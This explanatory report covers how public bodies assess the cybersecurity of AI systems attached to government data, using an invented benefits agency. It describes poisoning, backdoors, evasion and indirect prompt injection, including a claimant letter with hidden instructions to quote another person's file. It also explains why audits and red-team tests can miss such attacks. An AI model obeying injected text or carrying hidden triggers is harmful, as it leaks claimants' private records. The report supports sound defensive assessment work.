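# Cybersecurity assessment of AI systems used in public-sector data infrastructure

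## AI systems in public data infrastructure and what a security assessment must cover

Public data infrastructure consists of the registers, databases, exchange links and storage through which public bodies collect, share and use data. Examples include a population register, a tax authority's income records, a benefits office's case files and the connections that let one office look up what another holds. Governments now attach AI systems to this infrastructure to sort applications, search files and draft letters. The core of such a system is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers (weights) fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The system also includes the data, software, hardware and user accounts around the model, and the people who work with it.

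A security assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong through attack or misuse, how likely it is, how bad it would be and whether the protective measures are enough. Assessors have long done this for ordinary software, but learned models complicate the work because an attacker can sometimes change what a model does without breaking into anything, by supplying the data it learns from or reads. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), published by the French cybersecurity authority ANSSI and co-signed by agencies from 18 other countries, covers the whole system as well as its AI components, because an AI system faces every threat that other information systems face and some of its own.

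### How many AI systems governments use

The United States publishes a yearly inventory of AI "use cases", which are specific scenarios in which an agency uses AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 use cases for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 number. Agencies marked 445 as high-impact, a label for uses in which AI is the principal basis for an outcome. About half of the Social Security Administration's use cases (17) support service delivery and benefits processing.

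The total mixes live systems with plans, pilots and abandoned projects. Agencies had already retired about 9% of the entries, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Of the entries that give a stage, Brookings puts nearly 60% at the pilot or pre-deployment stage. That leaves very roughly a third in daily operation. NASA accounts for over a quarter of the increase, having gone from 18 entries to 425, but it told FedScoop that the jump came from changed reporting and not from any major change in its use of AI.

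The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives 378 use cases for the Defense Department as of February 2026, which brings the known federal total to about 4,000. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the Department of Veterans Affairs' 367 systems as operating, but they probably include pilots, because Brookings' percentages for the department work out to almost exactly 367 inventory entries.

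A count of entries is also a poor guide to how many people can use each system. A White House budget official said at an event covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Data from smaller countries is more limited. For its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre sent a questionnaire to 77 public-sector representatives and got 12 replies. Six said that some of their staff could use a cloud-based language model, and one said that all of them could.

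### An invented benefits agency

Consider a benefits agency, invented for illustration, that holds linked records on 2 million people and runs two AI systems.

System A is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. It scores each new claim and flags some for a caseworker to review. The agency retrains it every month on the caseworkers' decisions.

System B is an assistant built on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. When a caseworker has to answer a claimant, System B fetches the relevant case files and the claimant's letters, places them in the language model's input and drafts a reply. The fetching step, called retrieval, lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data. A caseworker reads each draft before it goes out. If the agency let System B send replies or change payments on its own, System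 B would be an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text.

For example, a woman claiming housing support fills in an online form, and the agency adds her income from the tax register and her address from the population register. Scripts correct the dates, merge duplicates and turn her answers into numbers, for instance by rescaling every income to lie between 0 and 1. System A takes these numbers and returns a high score, so the claim goes to a caseworker, who asks for a payslip and then approves the claim. The agency stores the approval as the claim's label, the answer the model should have given. At the end of the month, it adds the claim and label to the training data for the next version of System A. Staff scan her letters into her case file, and System B retrieves them from there. The finished reply goes into the same file, where System B may retrieve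 it next time.

A data pipeline is the set of steps that collect, clean, label and store data and feed it to a model, both in training and in use. At this agency the pipeline is a loop, so a false entry can produce a wrong answer and later return as a training example or a retrieved document.

### Where an attacker can enter

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) divides AI systems into five components: learned models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environment and hardware. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argue that ordinary intrusion is often more practical than a mathematically designed attack on a model.

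A machine-learning model is distributed as a file, which can contain malicious code. Developers often share models in Python's Pickle format, which can run code when someone loads the file. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the platform Hugging Face in early 2024, and others were still turning up a year later. An intruder with access to System A's weights can also edit them, changing its outputs without visibly changing the surrounding program.

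Data gives attackers the most opportunities because so many people handle it. Few organisations can afford to collect and label all their data themselves, so they use outside datasets, and an attacker could get in through any supplier or labeller. Attackers can also target the steps that prepare the data. If one altered the script that rescales incomes, every score from System A would shift, even though the model itself had not changed since the agency tested it. Language models can be attacked through plain text.

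Software infrastructure means the libraries and frameworks that developers use to build and run models. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package to the public index of Python software and named it "torchtriton", the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The standard installer gave priority to the public index, so people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version could receive the attackers' package instead. That package collected usernames, system settings and files from their home directories and sent them out.

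The run-time environment is where the finished model runs, often on weaker machines than those that trained it. To make the model fit on these machines, engineers quantise it, storing each weight less precisely, for example as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Academic researchers have built models in which the small distortions from this compression trigger harmful behaviour. An assessor who tests only the full-precision version of such a model would miss that behaviour.

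Hardware attacks are the most demanding to carry out. In one, an attacker with physical access to a computer reads the unencrypted traffic between it and its graphics processor and reconstructs the entire model from that traffic. A benefits agency that rents cloud machines has to rely on the provider to keep such attackers out.

### Security properties and the elements of risk

Specialists describe the damage from an attack in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. The agency loses it when a claimant's medical letter reaches a stranger. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and free of unauthorised change. System A has lost it if it approves one fraud ring's claims. Availability means that people can use a service when they need it. If System B stops responding for a week, letters pile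 up and payments may arrive late.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US government's reference list of attacks on AI, uses the same scheme, with "privacy" in place of the "confidentiality" used in older security texts. For systems that generate text or images, it adds misuse, in which someone bypasses the owner's restrictions to obtain harmful output.

When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), it named four elements of a classic assessment: threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood. A threat is a person or event that could cause harm. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre distinguishes state-aligned groups from criminals and activists, and adds insiders, including staff who mean no harm but paste case files into an unapproved chatbot. A vulnerability is a weakness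 that a threat can exploit, such as a shared password or an AI model that follows instructions in a letter it is processing. Likelihood is the chance that a threat exploits a vulnerability within a given period, and impact is the resulting damage.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance in any year of exposing 1,000 case files. The expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 files a year. A control that cuts the chance to 2% leaves a residual risk of 20 files a year. A one-in-100,000 annual chance of losing all 2 million records has the same expected loss, so an assessor should report likelihood and impact separately as well as multiplied together.

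### Types of attack

Poisoning and evasion both lead a model to wrong answers, and people often confuse them. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A fraud ring could poison System A by spending several months filing genuine claims that share an odd but harmless feature. Caseworkers would approve the claims, and the retrained model would learn to treat the feature as a sign of honesty. Evasion means changing an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. For example, a claimant who learns that System A reacts to large round sums could report uneven ones instead.

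Evasion and poisoning need different remedies. Rejecting the doctored claim ends an evasion, while a poisoned model stays wrong until the agency cleans the data and retrains. Monthly retraining gives the agency regular opportunities to make this repair, but it also gives an attacker twelve chances a year to poison the model. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved models that their owners kept updating on newly received data.

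A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Attackers can plant one through poisoned data or by changing the weights directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Prompt injection is text that a language model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page. For example, a claimant's letter might include a line in white print telling System B to quote from another person's file. The weakness arises because developers feed instructions and data to the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

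Other attacks reveal confidential information. In membership inference, an attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. The attacker typically has the record already and learns only whether it was used, but this can still do harm if, say, the agency trained the model only on people under investigation for fraud. In training-data extraction, the attacker recovers the contents of training records from the model, such as a name with an address or phone number.

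In model extraction, an attacker steals the model by sending it many queries and using the answers to work out its weights or build an imitation. With a copy of System A, a fraud ring could rehearse evasions in private. Smith and Ingram use the same term for stealing training data, whereas Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two. Their usage is more helpful because the defences differ. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a model, protects training records but gives no guarantee against copying the model.

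If System B quotes another person's case file in a reply, it has leaked a document it retrieved. This can happen even if the file was never in the training data, so the fix is to change access rights rather than the model's training.

The attacks also require different kinds of access, which Vassilev and colleagues classify broadly as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | Property mainly at risk |
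|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add or change training records | Integrity, availability |
| Backdoor through poisoned data | Change training records and, later, an input | Integrity |
| Evasion | Change an input | Integrity |
| Indirect prompt injection | Change a document that the model will read | Any of the three |
| Membership inference | Send queries to the model | Confidentiality |
| Training-data extraction | Send queries to the model | Confidentiality |
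| Model extraction | Send queries to the model | Confidentiality |

Researchers usually report how well such attacks work as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieved the attack's stated goal. A rate of 40% means that 40% of those attempts succeeded, not that the agency has a 40% chance of being attacked this year.

### What sets public bodies apart

Any claimant can send a benefits agency claims and letters, and an attacker may need no other access for poisoning, evasion or indirect prompt injection. A private firm can close an account or ignore an unknown sender, but a benefits agency generally has to accept and consider what people submit. It therefore has to make the systems that process these submissions safe to expose to malicious input.

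The people in the records have even less choice. Someone who needs housing support cannot choose another agency to provide it, and employers must report wages whether or not their staff trust the tax authority's systems. A breach therefore harms people who never agreed to the risk, many of whom lack the savings to cover a delayed payment. An assessor who counts only the agency's losses will miss most of the harm.

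Public bodies also link their registers, which makes the registers useful. If an attacker enters a wrong address in the population register, it reaches System A without further effort, and an account that can search one register may also give access to another. ANSSI recommends keeping track of every connection between an AI system and the rest of the network, and checking that the task requires it.

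Most public bodies do not build the models they run. Brookings reports that contractors took part in 72% of the fully deployed use cases in the US inventory, though most entries give no details about who developed them. A buyer may not know what data a model was trained on and may have no right to inspect its weights. Shared suppliers also concentrate risk. NCSC-IE warns that a breach at one provider of real-time data could disrupt several public services at once.

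### How a security assessment differs from neighbouring procedures

Public bodies put new systems through several procedures with similar names. ANSSI's checklist has separate entries for a risk analysis, a data protection impact assessment and regular security audits, and its advice to policy-makers adds certification. These procedures assess different things, and passing one is little evidence that a system would pass the others.

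A privacy impact assessment, called a data protection impact assessment in European law, examines how the planned use of personal data will affect the people concerned and whether that use is necessary and proportionate. These issues arise even if nobody attacks the system. System A could be well defended and still collect more data about claimants than the agency needs. It could also be easy to poison despite having a sound legal basis.

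An audit compares what an organisation does with a set of requirements. The auditor, ideally independent, might find that an agency reviews access rights every quarter, as its policy requires, without asking whether quarterly is often enough. In certification, an outside body attests that a product, service or organisation meets a published standard. A certificate has a defined scope, so one that covers a supplier's data centre may not cover the language model running inside it.

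An authorisation to operate is a senior official's decision to let a system go live, perhaps with conditions, after reading the security assessment and accepting the residual risk on the organisation's behalf. For most software, that decision can stand until somebody makes a significant change. NCSC-IE argues that assessment of AI has to be continuous, because new data and model updates can create vulnerabilities after deployment. In System A, the model that the official approved in January has already been replaced by February. The authorisation therefore has to cover the retraining process as well: who may add data, which tests each new version must pass, and who can restore the previous version.

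## Requirements and control lists used to assess AI systems on paper

Before an official can authorise System A, someone has to compile a file to support the decision. Much of that file comes from documentary assessment, in which an assessor compares a system with a list of requirements. For each requirement, the assessor gathers evidence, such as a written policy, an export of account permissions or an interview with an administrator, and records whether the agency meets it. Documentary assessment does not involve trying to attack the system. It usually comes first because it costs little compared with an attack exercise and an agency can apply it to a system that exists only as a design.

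Some of these lists are laws. Others are standards or advice that a public body is free to ignore, and several are still drafts.

### How NIST adapts its control catalogue to AI

US federal agencies select their security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The controls address dangers ranging from hostile attacks to human error and natural disasters. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for the sixth entry in the access control family. A second number in brackets, as in SC-07(10), marks an enhancement, which strengthens or extends a basic control.

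NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general. For particular technologies, it uses overlays, which are sets of controls from the catalogue adapted to the technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can modify a control, add guidance or fill in a value left open in the catalogue, such as how often to run a scan. NIST chose overlays for AI because agencies and companies wanted practical instructions and asked it not to duplicate existing work.

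In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the first AI overlay, which covers predictive AI. Predictive AI uses past data to estimate outcomes or sort cases, as System A does. NIST considers two uses, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants' résumés. The résumé screener closely resembles System A because members of the public supply its input and the employer updates the model after interviews and hires.

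NIST assumes that the AI system is "moderate impact" and that the organisation already has a working security programme and has put in place the moderate baseline, the standard set of controls for that level. On the US federal scale, moderate impact means that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do serious harm, but not severe or catastrophic harm. A benefits agency with linked records on 2 million people might reasonably rate its systems as high impact, and would then need more controls than the moderate baseline the overlay starts from. NIST asked reviewers about the moderate-impact assumption and plans to revisit it.

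NIST first maps attacks to controls. It takes the attacks from the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that sorts attacks into a hierarchy by type of machine learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each attack has a code, and NIST looks for the controls that would prevent or limit it. NIST then marks the controls already in the moderate baseline, since the organisation should have those. Finally, it tailors each control to the use case and states whether the control applies during model training, deployment or maintenance, or continuously.

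The outline has eleven worked examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline, including least privilege and vulnerability scanning. The other six are additions, including a control against exfiltration (the removal of data or the model itself) and one on quality metrics. For the latter, an organisation sets its own measures, which can include resilience to known attacks, and NIST does not expect it to deploy a model that fails them.

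NIST adds explanation to all eleven example controls but does not change the wording of any requirement. It fills in an open value only for vulnerability scanning, which should happen at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. If the benefits agency counts each retraining as a significant change, it has to scan System A at least twelve times a year. An agency that complied with the other ten controls before the overlay would still comply afterwards, at least on paper.

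NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements it may include. They cover differential privacy, penetration testing and records of where components and data came from. One would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The agency can require a format for its online form, but it cannot accept claims only from people it trusts.

On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) announced the draft alongside a new, separate index of attacks on agents. The January outline uses the 2025 codes, so NIST will probably have to revise the mapping, especially for agents.

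### Least privilege, worked through

Least privilege (AC-06) means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. According to the January outline, the control is in the moderate baseline, so the agency should already apply it to staff accounts. NIST marks it as continuous and adds that an organisation may manage access to the AI system through its general identity and access management.

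The AI-specific guidance extends the control from people to programs, including services, AI agents and data pipelines. NIST suggests that organisations consider giving each training pipeline, inference service (the program that runs the finished model) and monitoring agent its own identity. Each service account should have access only to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs. NIST expects these permissions to change over the system's life.

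In System A, the monthly training job needs to read caseworkers' past decisions and save a new model version in a test area. The scoring service needs to read the current model and new claims, and write scores. The monitoring program needs to read only the scores and logs. None of the three programs' accounts should be able to move a model from the test area into live use. A named member of staff can do that after checking the test results. An intruder who took over the scoring service could then issue false scores but could not relabel old claims or replace the model, as they could if all three programs shared one account.

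The entry ends with the codes of two attacks from the taxonomy, AML.011 and AML.013. It omits the codes for attacks on the privacy of data and models, which NIST attaches to the exfiltration control, although an account with too much access would also help an attacker carry out those attacks. An assessor should therefore treat the codes as a starting point.

AC-06 also does not protect System A from the fraud ring that poisons it with genuine claims, because the ring needs only the public form to submit them. The assessor has to look for another control against that attack, such as checks on the training data before each retraining.

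### Planned volumes and the change of name

NIST plans five reports. NISTIR 8605 will explain the method, 8605A will cover predictive AI, 8605B generative AI, 8605C developers of AI systems, and 8605D agents. System A falls under 8605A and System B under 8605B. If the agency let System B send replies by itself, the agency would also need 8605D. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way but does not require anyone to use them.

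In January, NIST aimed to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the end of June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the responsible group, gave a target of summer for the predictive draft and late summer or early autumn for the agent draft, with final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In early December, the latest item listed on the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline. An assessor of System A can therefore consult eleven examples and a list of candidates, while an assessor of System B has little more than the planned volume's title and a short description of its use case.

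A companion document, also in draft, applies NIST's more general Cybersecurity Framework to AI (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence [Cyber AI Profile]*).

The page's title dates from 20 October 2026. An executive order of 29 September directed federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and NIST renamed the project. NIST did not change earlier documents, so an assessor has to search under both names. The new name does not imply superhuman ability, because the page also applies it to predictive systems, which include résumé screeners.

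### Ireland's risk assessment and guidelines

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote its 2026 risk assessment specifically for public bodies. It reviewed standards and threat reports, checked its design with the government group GovCORE, ran a survey that drew twelve replies, and interviewed some public bodies before drafting the document. NCSC-IE asks each body to start by identifying what it has to protect, and provides six groups of assets to work from.

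| Asset group | Example at the benefits agency | Some of the threats NCSC-IE lists |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Claims, letters, training records | Data poisoning, model inversion, exfiltration |
| Identity and access management | System B's account for reading case files | Prompt injection, excessive agency |
| ICT infrastructure, including AI models | Servers, System A's weights | Stolen credentials, model extraction |
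| AI agents | System B, if it could change payments | Manipulation through prompt injection or poisoning |
| Operational processes | The steps from claim to payment | Data poisoning, leaked system prompts |
| Vendors | The supplier of System B's language model | Supply-chain attacks, model extraction |

Model inversion here means using a model's answers to reconstruct training data or infer facts about the people in it. Excessive agency means an AI system has more permissions, functions or independence than its job requires. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a language model.

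NCSC-IE assigns 23 risks to five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end-of-life. Development has the most, with eight, and end-of-life has two, both about models, datasets and logs that nobody secured or deleted.

The phases suit a system that an agency builds once and runs for years, but System A goes through most of them every month, including retirement. After a year, a server may hold a dozen old versions of the model, each fitted to claimants' records.

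NCSC-IE describes nine main types of threat but does not include evasion, although System A's most likely attacker is a claimant who adjusts figures to avoid a flag. NCSC-IE says that the list is not exhaustive and leaves each body to judge how likely and how harmful each risk is, so the document works as a catalogue from which to start an assessment.

The controls are in a companion document, NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, which sets out seven principles across the same five phases. Each principle has questions for the public body to answer. They include whether it has protected the training data pipeline against poisoning, whether it retests the system after a change to the model or dataset, and whether the test plan covers prompt injection and data extraction where relevant. The body must also answer whether it has completed an independent verification or a red-team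 exercise, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

System B fits neither of the two scenarios that NCSC-IE works through. In the first, staff paste or upload documents into a browser-based assistant. They may not submit case files or personal data, and they upload only documents they have inspected in full, because an outside file may contain an indirect prompt injection. System B, however, fetches claimants' letters automatically. In the second scenario, a department builds an assistant for the public and its caseworkers, and excludes live case files and personal data from everything the assistant can search. System B needs the case file to draft a reply. The agency would therefore have to go back to the questions and work out its own controls.

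The guidelines are advisory, and NCSC-IE warns that nothing in them confirms that a body meets its legal obligations. It recommends using them within CyFun, a general security framework, and expects CyFun certification to become available in Ireland in 2027. As of June 2026, NCSC-IE had not published the mapping between the guidelines and CyFun, or the workbook in which project teams would record their evidence.

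### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these requirements law. It places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it into use under its own name. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on data protection, summarises Article 15 as requiring providers of high-risk systems to ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the system's purpose throughout the system's life. Providers must also make these systems resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance.

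Article 15 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against several attacks specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning (which the Act defines as tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must cover prevention, detection and response. Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general duty of resilience seems to cover it, since the attacker is altering the system's outputs. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could matter for System A, because its flags determine which claims caseworkers examine more closely and therefore what it learns next.

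Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Those most relevant to public bodies are in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Under essential services, the annex includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. System A uses personal data to score individual claimants, so it is very likely high-risk. System B is probably not, as long as its drafts only explain decisions that caseworkers have already made.

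None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers access to essential services.

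Systems already in use when the duties start generally come under the Act only after a significant change in design. Under the text adopted in 2024, those meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 in any case. System A would probably benefit from this grace period if it is running before the duties start, but the agency would have to decide whether monthly retraining ever amounts to a significant change in design. Refitting the same model to another month of claims probably would not, though replacing the type of model surely would.

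In the meantime, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation still requires the agency, like anyone else who controls personal data, to secure that data in proportion to the risk, whether or not a learned model is involved.

For most Annex III uses, including benefits, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. If the agency built System A for its own use, it is the provider and would assess its own work.

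### NIS2 and the ETSI standard

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies to organisations rather than to particular AI systems. It covers central government bodies, and each member state decides whether to include local ones. Covered bodies must analyse their risks, control access, secure their suppliers, plan for disruption and have procedures for checking whether their measures work. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures. After a significant incident, the body must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

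NIS2 does not list attacks on models, but it covers the systems on which models run. If a prompt injection made System B disclose hundreds of case files, the agency could not delay its report by arguing that nobody had broken into a server. As a directive, NIS2 takes effect through national law. In its 2026 assessment, NCSC-IE still described the Irish implementing law as upcoming.

EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It has 13 principles and covers the same five phases that Ireland uses. Developers and operators have to analyse threats, including AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. They also have to test a system before release or deployment. The standard is voluntary, but a public body can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. NCSC-IE based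 its guidelines largely on EN 304 223 and refers organisations to the standard if they need formal conformance or evidence for each provision.

This could help the benefits agency with System B, whose language model comes from a supplier. The agency cannot inspect the training data, but it can require the supplier to show which provisions it meets and how it tested them.

### Testing and authorisation in US federal agencies

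The AI overlays are optional for US federal agencies, but a federal standard, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue on which the overlays are based. The assessment and the authorisation to operate then follow the same process for a classifier as for a payroll database.

The White House budget office set AI-specific rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. For high-impact uses, such as decisions on public benefits, agencies must carry out an impact assessment, test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and keep monitoring it for harm to its performance and security. An agency that cannot see a supplier's model or data may test the service by sending it queries and observing the outputs. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons.

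The memorandum does not require a test that imitates an attacker. An agency could satisfy the testing rule by measuring System A's accuracy on 10,000 ordinary past claims, without learning anything about evasion or poisoning.

The US government also tests some models before agencies buy them. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit models to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examines their implications for national security. Washington Technology reported that the press release announcing the agreements had disappeared from the government's website by the following week. Such tests cover only the model, so they cannot establish whether an agency has given it access to too many case files.

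### The lists compared

| List | Binding or voluntary | Who assesses | Model-specific attacks named | Is a test required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlay for predictive AI (2026 outline) | Voluntary | The organisation or its assessor | Poisoning, evasion, extraction of data and models | Not yet settled; penetration testing is a candidate |
| NCSC-IE guidelines | Voluntary | The public body | Poisoning, prompt injection, jailbreaks, data extraction | No, but they ask about red-teaming |
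| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 | Usually the provider | Data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks | Yes, under Article 9, but no set attack test |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | The body, under a national supervisor | None | Bodies must check that measures work, by any method |
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Developer, operator or outside assessor | Poisoning, model inversion, membership inference | Yes, before release and deployment |
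| M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | The agency | None | Yes for high-impact uses, but not an attack test |

None of the binding lists in the table names prompt injection, the attack to which System B is most exposed. The lists' age is part of the reason, since the EU wrote NIS2 before public bodies used language models to read their mail.

### What a completed list can establish

A shared list makes assessments comparable. If forty agencies answer the same questions about training data, a ministry can see which have no checks, and next year's assessor can see what changed. Informal reviews by each agency's own experts might go deeper, but they would be hard to compare.

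Assessors can also use lists to find risks that developers overlooked, because the people who write such lists have seen more failures than any one project team. The developers of System B, for example, probably thought hard about wrong answers in its drafts but may never have considered what happens to its search index when the agency replaces the system. NCSC-IE's list covers this, as well as old passwords and access keys.

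The main objection to relying on these lists is that a control can be present but ineffective. Suppose the agency applies AC-06 to System B. It gives the assistant its own account, documents why the account needs to read case files, and removes every other permission. Since any caseworker might ask about any claimant, the account can read all 2 million records. The assessor finds that the permissions match the document and marks the control as met. A claimant's letter with hidden instructions could still lead System B to quote a stranger's file. If the account could open only the files of the caseworker using it, say 200 of them, the same attack could reach only those files, but the assessor could mark the control as met under either arrangement.

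The wording of the guidance makes this outcome more likely. NIST asks organisations to "consider" separate identities for programs, so an agency can comply by considering the idea and rejecting it.

Defenders of the catalogues reasonably reply that having a control was never meant to be equated with being secure. NIST distinguishes a control's strength from assurance, the measure of confidence that the control provides the protection. SP 800-53A, its guide for assessors, lists three methods: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing. The catalogue also has entries for penetration testing (CA-08), in which specialists try to break in, and continuous monitoring (CA-07). On this view, assessors who only read documents are at fault for leaving the assessment incomplete.

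That answer works better for ordinary software than for System A. The baseline for high-impact systems includes penetration testing (CA-08), but the moderate baseline, on which NIST is building its overlays, does not. In the January outline, CA-08 and continuous monitoring (CA-07) are among the 48 candidate controls that have no AI-specific guidance yet. A conventional tester could probe the agency's network and passwords for two weeks, find nothing and satisfy CA-08 without filing any doctored claims. In the outline's worked example on monitoring, NIST expects automated tools to identify poisoning and evasion attempts. The outline sets no detection rate for these tools, and it is hard to see what would trigger an alert when every poisoned record is a genuine claim.

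An assessor should therefore give more weight to a "no" on these lists than to a "yes". If nobody checks System A's training data, the agency has a weakness it can fix, and the assessor doesn't need an experiment to prove it. Even if the data is checked, the assessor still has to find out what the checks would catch.

The same goes for questions about testing. An agency can truthfully say it has completed a red-team exercise even if the testers tried only three attacks, on a model it has since replaced. The assessor should ask for the date, the model version, the attacks tried and the attack success rate. NIST (2026) has called for a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. For System A, this would mean repeating at least the most important attack tests before each new version goes live.

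## Mathematical limits on what tests can prove

Suppose the agency's testers send System B 300 letters containing hidden instructions, and none works. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but System B may still be vulnerable. If one such letter in 200 worked, a 300-letter test would still show no successes about 22% of the time. An assessor can calculate how much such a result rules out. For some attacks, researchers have also proved that no practical test would find the problem, and for others they have found guarantees that do not depend on testing.

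### What a clean test establishes

Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%. If p were higher, more than 95% of tests of this length would include at least one success. Solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the same rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for complications they have not yet seen after treating more than 30 patients.

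For the 300 letters, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. But an attacker can send more than one letter, and if each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k letters succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a rate of 1%, the chance for a hundred letters is about 63%. This is the worst case that the test leaves open, and the true rate could also be zero. To get the worst case for a hundred letters below 10%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. A result of 0% from 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, so an assessor can do little with a percentage unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

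Even large tests are weak evidence when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how well a test of 520 prompts with no failures distinguishes a system that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails half as often. The worse system is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to produce this result, so it should barely change an assessor's view of which system they are testing.

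Better attacks provide more evidence than extra prompts. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one. At the low failure rates above, the same evidence would take about 4,400 clean prompts. A campaign that beats 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones succeeds more often overall, but it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one. The agency's testers could check their attacks by first running them on a copy of System B with its defences switched off.

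### Why the bound fails when attackers adapt

The 3/n bound assumes the attempts are independent. If the testers wrote ten letters and reworded each thirty times, the 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than ten would, and ten clean attempts give an upper bound of about 26%.

It also assumes that real attacks resemble the test letters, but attackers have good reason to make theirs different. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every letter has a 1% chance of working, or that 1% of letters work every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds a working letter can keep sending it, and the 63% figure is far too low for every later attempt. Attackers also learn from the replies they get, while the testers' 300 letters stay the same. As Kaur points out, a measured rate depends on the model, the attack procedure and the scoring rule together, so a new attacker can change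 the rate even if the model stays the same.

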